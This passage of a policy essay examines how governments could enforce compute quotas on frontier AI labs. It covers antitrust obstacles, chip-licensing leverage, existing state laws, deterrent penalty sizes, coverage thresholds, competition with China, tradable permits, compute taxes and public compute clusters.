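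The plaintiffs object to rivals agreeing to slow down together. They accept that a company may slow down on its own, and that companies may ask Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption. To win, the plaintiffs will have to show that the companies' public statements amounted to an agreement, which looks difficult if each company only said that it liked Amodei's ideas. A signed agreement to cap research compute would be much easier to challenge in court.

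Amodei anticipated the problem in the essay, where he asked the government to mediate talks between labs or at least enable them through "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or legislation to begin the work. Both can be right, because a lab can log its GPU-hours, publish the shares and adopt a safety floor without talking to other labs. A waiver becomes important when labs want to agree on a common cap.

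The labs may not get an antitrust exemption. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies one. The US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) found that most of the antitrust experts it asked opposed a formal exemption, though they welcomed guidance from regulators. The White House has been relaxed about competition in AI. Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026) reports that Ryan Baasch, a senior economic official, did not see a concentration problem among "at least five frontier AI labs". But the White House's attitude gives the labs little protection from private lawsuits like the one in California.

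Without a waiver, labs could keep to the safer kinds of cooperation. Gan notes that federal guidance applies a "rule of reason" to qualifying research ventures and standard-setting, which weighs their benefits against the harm to competition. A shared method for converting GPU-hours looks like a technical standard, but a shared ceiling of 20 percent looks much more like a limit on output, even if customers get more compute in the short run. An independent auditor could collect each lab's figures separately, so rivals wouldn't have to exchange research plans.

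A cap set by law largely avoids the problem, since a company that obeys a statute hasn't made a private deal with its competitors.

### Chips and contracts as leverage

Governments could also make a quota a condition of getting something that labs need. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that developers should get the latest AI chips only if they take part in a regulatory scheme, and should be allowed to train potentially risky systems only if they accept oversight. A compute quota could be one of the conditions. This relies on chip suppliers' ability to refuse a customer, which Sastry and colleagues call excludability.

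For a fast-growing lab, losing access to new chips would hurt far more than a modest fine. If a lab's compute normally quadruples in a year, three months without deliveries would leave it with 29 percent less compute than planned. A regulator could also halt deliveries quickly, while a lawsuit over a fine might last longer than the takeoff.

Cloud companies could write similar conditions into their contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic, but they have little reason to do so unprompted, because they earn money from every hour a lab rents. Contracts also wouldn't cover Google, which owns most of the chips it uses. A licence would cover both labs that rent chips and labs that own them, though it would normally need a statute.

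### What current law offers

In an earlier essay, excerpted in *From The Adolescence of Technology by Dario Amodei*, Amodei wrote that the commercial race makes it increasingly hard to focus on the risks of autonomous AI, and that legislation is the only solution. Three American states now have laws on frontier AI, but none reserves a share of compute for safety or caps the share used for capability research.

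| Law or proposal | What a quota could build on | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, with penalties for breaking them; protection for whistleblowers | A compute share, or a duty to report one |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Registration, published frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours | The same |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Yearly independent audits, starting in 2028 | A compute share for the auditors to check |
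| Great American AI Act, a federal draft from June 2026 | Compulsory outside audits, transparency reports, protection for whistleblowers | Its main duties concern disclosure and audits, not how labs divide their compute |
| California's SB 27, introduced in December 2026 | A cap on research compute and a possible safety minimum | The percentage, and enactment |

California's SB 53 is the best existing law for enforcing a compute quota. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* calls it the first state statute aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of frontier AI. Large developers must publish a safety framework, and those that fail to follow their own may have to pay up to $1 million per violation, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. A lab that committed in its framework to devote at least 10 percent of its compute to safety, and then fell short,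 could therefore face a state penalty. OpenAI never faced one over its 2023 pledge.

But no lab has to include a quota, and a penalty for breaking promises gives companies a reason to promise less. According to Mowshowitz, Calvin complained that Anthropic had written a weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its voluntary policy, and that the framework placed no binding requirements on the models it uses internally. Amodei defended this too on grounds of flexibility. A lab could likewise announce an ambitious quota in a blog post and leave it out of the document that the state can enforce.

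SB 53 also has a confidential reporting channel that could be used to enforce a quota. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, and the law exempts these summaries from public records requests. Legislators could require developers to include GPU-hours in the same reports. From 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, which gives legislators a regular occasion to add this requirement.

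New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes the Illinois law as the first state law to require annual independent audits of these companies. If a legislature adopts a quota, the Illinois auditors could be valuable because they will already know the labs.

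The federal draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* from Rep. Obernolte's office, has sections on transparency, independent verification and whistleblowers. EY says the draft is more than 250 pages long and that its requirements include third-party audits.

A federal law could also remove state rules without replacing them. Anthropic circulated a draft bill in Congress that would have overridden significant parts of state law. Calvin objected that it also seemed to set a very high bar for the government to block a company's development or deployment of AI. Amodei conceded that the company could have handled the matter better. If Congress passed a similar bill without a quota, it might override a California cap.

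### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose a lab takes 10 million GPU-hours from its safety quota and uses them for capability research. At $2 an hour, it gains $20 million. If the auditor has a 50 percent chance of catching it, the penalty must exceed $40 million, because the lab expects to pay only half the time. In general:

smallest deterrent penalty = gain ÷ probability of detection

| Chance of detection | Penalty needed if an hour is worth $2 | Penalty needed if an hour is worth $6 |
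|---|---|---|
| 90% | $22 million | $67 million |
| 50% | $40 million | $120 million |
| 10% | $200 million | $600 million |

The RAISE Act sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. These fines apply only to breaches of the Act's own duties, such as publishing a framework, so they wouldn't cover a missed quota. A fine of that size would also be far too small to enforce a quota. With a 50% chance of detection, it would deter only diversions of less than 250,000 GPU-hours, a fortieth of the amount diverted in the example.

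California's maximum fine applies to each violation, so the total depends on how a court counts violations. If every week below the quota were a separate violation, a lab that fell short for a whole quarter could owe $13 million, which is still too little. If every day counted, it could owe $91 million. A quota law should settle this in advance, ideally by setting the fine per missing GPU-hour.

The regulator could also make a lab that was caught supply the missing 10 million hours to its safety teams. The lab would then lose the $20 million gain as well as paying the fine, so with a 50% chance of being caught, a fine of just over $20 million would be enough to deter it.

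All these figures value an hour at what it costs to rent or what a customer would pay for it, but in a race it could be worth far more. Suppose the lab's capability research is capped at 20 million hours a quarter and the diversion raises its actual use to 30 million. By Gan's formulas, the lab gains about three weeks on its two rivals, and its chance of winning the prize rises by 1.1 percentage points. If the prize is worth $1 trillion, the extra 10 million hours cost $20 million and bring an expected gain of $11 billion. The prize is hypothetical, but Karpf notes that Anthropic has talked of a potential market of $30 trillion, so a lab's managers could easily believe in a $1 trillion prize.

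No legislature is likely to set a fine of over $22 billion for misusing three months' worth of safety compute. A penalty in GPU-hours would scale better, because it takes away the same thing the lab gained. If the regulator had a 50% chance of detecting the misuse, it would have to deduct more than 20 million hours from the lab's later allowance, which would leave this lab without capability research for a full quarter. Even that might not deter the lab if it expected to have an unbeatable lead before the penalty took effect. The regulator would therefore need the power to stop a training run while the case was still open.

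Better detection reduces the penalty needed to deter cheating, and employees may be the cheapest way to get it. The AI Futures Project thinks that if the government is willing to impose harsh penalties, interviews with protected whistleblowers could be enough to verify compute shares, though it would still prefer auditors inside the companies. Diverting 10 million GPU-hours would probably involve dozens of people, any of whom might report it. Fewer people would be involved if AI agents launched most of the experiments.

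### Which labs a rule should cover

A quota that misses one serious competitor loses much of its value. If two of Gan's three labs kept capability research at 5 percent and the third stayed at 50, the probability of catastrophe would be about 55 percent, compared with 40 percent if all three complied.

An elaborate compute log could cost small companies more than it is worth. Pistillo and colleagues discuss using compute thresholds to decide which developers a rule covers. For a quota, the threshold should depend on the total compute a company uses in a quarter. A revenue threshold, like New York's, would miss a start-up that has raised billions from investors but has nothing to sell yet.

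But a simple threshold discourages growth. If a 20 percent cap on capability research applied only to companies with at least 20 million GPU-hours a quarter, a company with 19 million could use them all for capability research. At 21 million it could use only 4.2 million, and it would have to grow to 95 million before it could use 19 million again. A better rule would exempt every company's first 10 million hours and apply the 20 percent cap to the rest. A company with 20 million hours could then use 12 million for capability research, and one with 100 million could use 28 million. The regulator would have to count affiliated companies together, or a large lab could split itself up to get several exemptions.

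A quota based on shares of compute is a poor fit for developers that release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own chips. Such a developer may serve few customers itself and use nearly all its compute for research. Requiring it to reserve at least 70 percent of its compute for customers would force it to change its business. An absolute allowance of research hours would suit it better.

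Gan's model gives some support for leniency. In it, labs that publish every capability finding immediately slow to the coordinated pace without a cap, because no lab can get ahead and every lab's research adds to a shared danger. But releasing a model's weights doesn't reveal how the developer trained it. Gan also points out that a delayed release restores part of the race, and that foreign rivals can read published findings too.

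### Rivals abroad

The most common objection to a national cap is that China would catch up. The AI Futures Project estimates the American lead at only 4 to 8 months. It replies that Chinese companies make much of their progress by training on the output of American models and using algorithms discovered in the United States, so they would have less to copy and steal if American labs slowed down. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped entirely.

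Together, these estimates imply that Chinese labs without new American work to draw on would need a year to make about six months' worth of progress, roughly half of today's American pace. By Greenblatt's formula, a 15 percent cap would slow American research to about 51 percent of its earlier speed if people did the work. A six-month American lead would then disappear in about 12 months if Chinese labs kept up the full earlier American pace, or in about 25 months if they slowed to 75 percent of it.

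So the reply is good if Chinese progress depends on American models, and much weaker if it doesn't. The 4-to-8-month lead and the one-year estimate both come from people who favour pacing. Still, a domestic cap is reversible, and the project would have the United States speed up again if China were about to take the lead. The project also expects American labs' security to be too poor to keep a superhuman model out of Chinese hands. If so, racing ahead would gain less than it seems to.

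An American statute can't regulate a developer that works entirely in China. Export controls on chips can limit the developer's compute, but they can't make it use any of that compute for safety. The project therefore regards a domestic quota as a step towards an international one, which might gain years of time instead of about one year. An international quota would also need stronger verification, since a government can hide data centres much more easily than a company can.

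### Trading permits

A regulator could issue permits for capability research and let labs trade them, instead of giving every lab the same cap. Each permit might cover a million GPU-hours. Labs that gain the most from research would buy permits from those that gain less, so the industry would lose less than under equal caps with the same total GPU-hours.

Permit trading works for many pollutants because a tonne does the same harm whoever emits it, but an hour of compute spent on capability research is probably more dangerous at the lab with the best model. Suppose three labs each have permits for 20 million hours, and the leader buys the other two labs' permits. The total stays at 60 million, but if research speed grows with the square root of compute, the leader works 1.73 times as fast as before. The frontier then advances sooner than it would under three fixed caps. A regulator could limit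 how many permits one lab may hold, but that would remove most of the reason for trading.

Trading suits a safety floor better. A lab without enough safety researchers could pay another lab or a nonprofit to use its safety compute hours, as long as the results were public. It would still have to do some safety work itself, because somebody has to study its unreleased models.

Existing proposals for tradable compute have other purposes. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) would give companies yearly allowances for the operations they use to serve consumers, but exempt training to avoid slowing research. This would encourage efficiency, but it would restrict the use of compute that supporters of pacing want to protect. Under the AI Futures Project's international plan, governments would cap the total production of compute and robots and auction permits. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative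 AI* (2026) considers this equivalent to a tax on compute and robots that pays for a universal income. Companies would find it harder to evade than an ordinary tax because they would have to buy the permits before building anything.

### A tax on chips

Gan notes that Jones (2025), in a paper on how much to spend on reducing AI risk, asks on the last page whether a tax on GPUs should fund safety research. Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI at the end of 2025 is 41 million H100-equivalent hours a day. A tax of 10 cents an hour on that compute would raise about $1.5 billion a year, enough to rent 5 percent of that number of hours at $2 each.

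A tax on all chips is easy to collect because only a few companies sell them, and no auditor has to decide what counts as safety research at each lab. Someone would still have to decide which research to fund. The tax also does little to slow capability research in particular, since a lab pays the same 10 cents for an hour of capability research as for an hour of serving customers. A tax on capability research alone would slow it more, but a regulator would need the same logs and definitions as for a cap.

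Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) gives the standard way to choose between a tax and a cap when the regulator doesn't know exactly how much it costs companies to cut back. Under a tax, companies cut until a further cut would cost them more than the tax, so the regulator can't be sure how much they will cut. Under a cap, the amount is certain and the cost isn't. For small errors, and with costs and benefits that change at a steady rate, the result is:

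advantage of a tax = σ² × (c − b) ÷ 2c²

Here c is how fast the cost of each further cut rises, b is how fast the benefit of each further cut falls, and σ² measures the regulator's uncertainty about the cost. The cap is better when b is larger than c. This would be the case if danger rose sharply once research passed a certain level, because missing the target by a little would then do a lot of harm.

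In Gan's figures for the three labs, by contrast, the benefit of each further cut rises. Cutting every lab from 10 percent to 5 removes nearly three times as much hazard per percentage point as cutting from 50 to 10. This makes b negative, so a tax is the better choice under the formula.

However, the formula assumes that the regulator knows the average cost and makes only small errors around it. An hour of capability research might be worth $2 to a lab, or over $1,000 in a race for a trillion-dollar prize. A $5 tax could end most capability research in the first case and have almost no effect in the second. With that much uncertainty, a cap is the better choice for slowing research, provided that the penalties deter labs from exceeding it. If the penalty is a fixed fine per excess hour, the cap works like a tax once a lab would rather pay than comply.

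Gan cites work by Guerreiro and colleagues (2023) showing that taxes also fall short when developers disagree about the risk. A lab that thinks its research is safe will pay the tax and continue, even though it may be the lab that most needs to slow down.

### Public compute

Governments can also provide compute for safety and beneficial research. SB 53 set up a consortium to design CalCompute, a public cloud cluster for "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable AI". According to ZwillGen, the consortium must send the legislature a design and a funding plan by January 1, 2027. At the federal level, a draft bill from Sen. Blackburn's office includes a title on the National AI Research Resource, whose pilot relied on the ageing Summit supercomputer.

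The amounts needed are small by the labs' standards. A public cluster of 10,000 H100s would provide nearly 88 million GPU-hours a year, worth about $175 million at $2 each. That is less than one eighth of what a 5 percent floor would have required from OpenAI alone at the end of 2025, but it would be an enormous increase for outside groups like the Center for AI Safety, which has 80 chips.

Public grants don't require access to a lab's records and raise no antitrust questions. They suit medical and other beneficial research especially well, since most of it doesn't depend on a lab's unreleased models. But they don't stop the labs from racing each other, and research on the newest models would still need the labs' cooperation.
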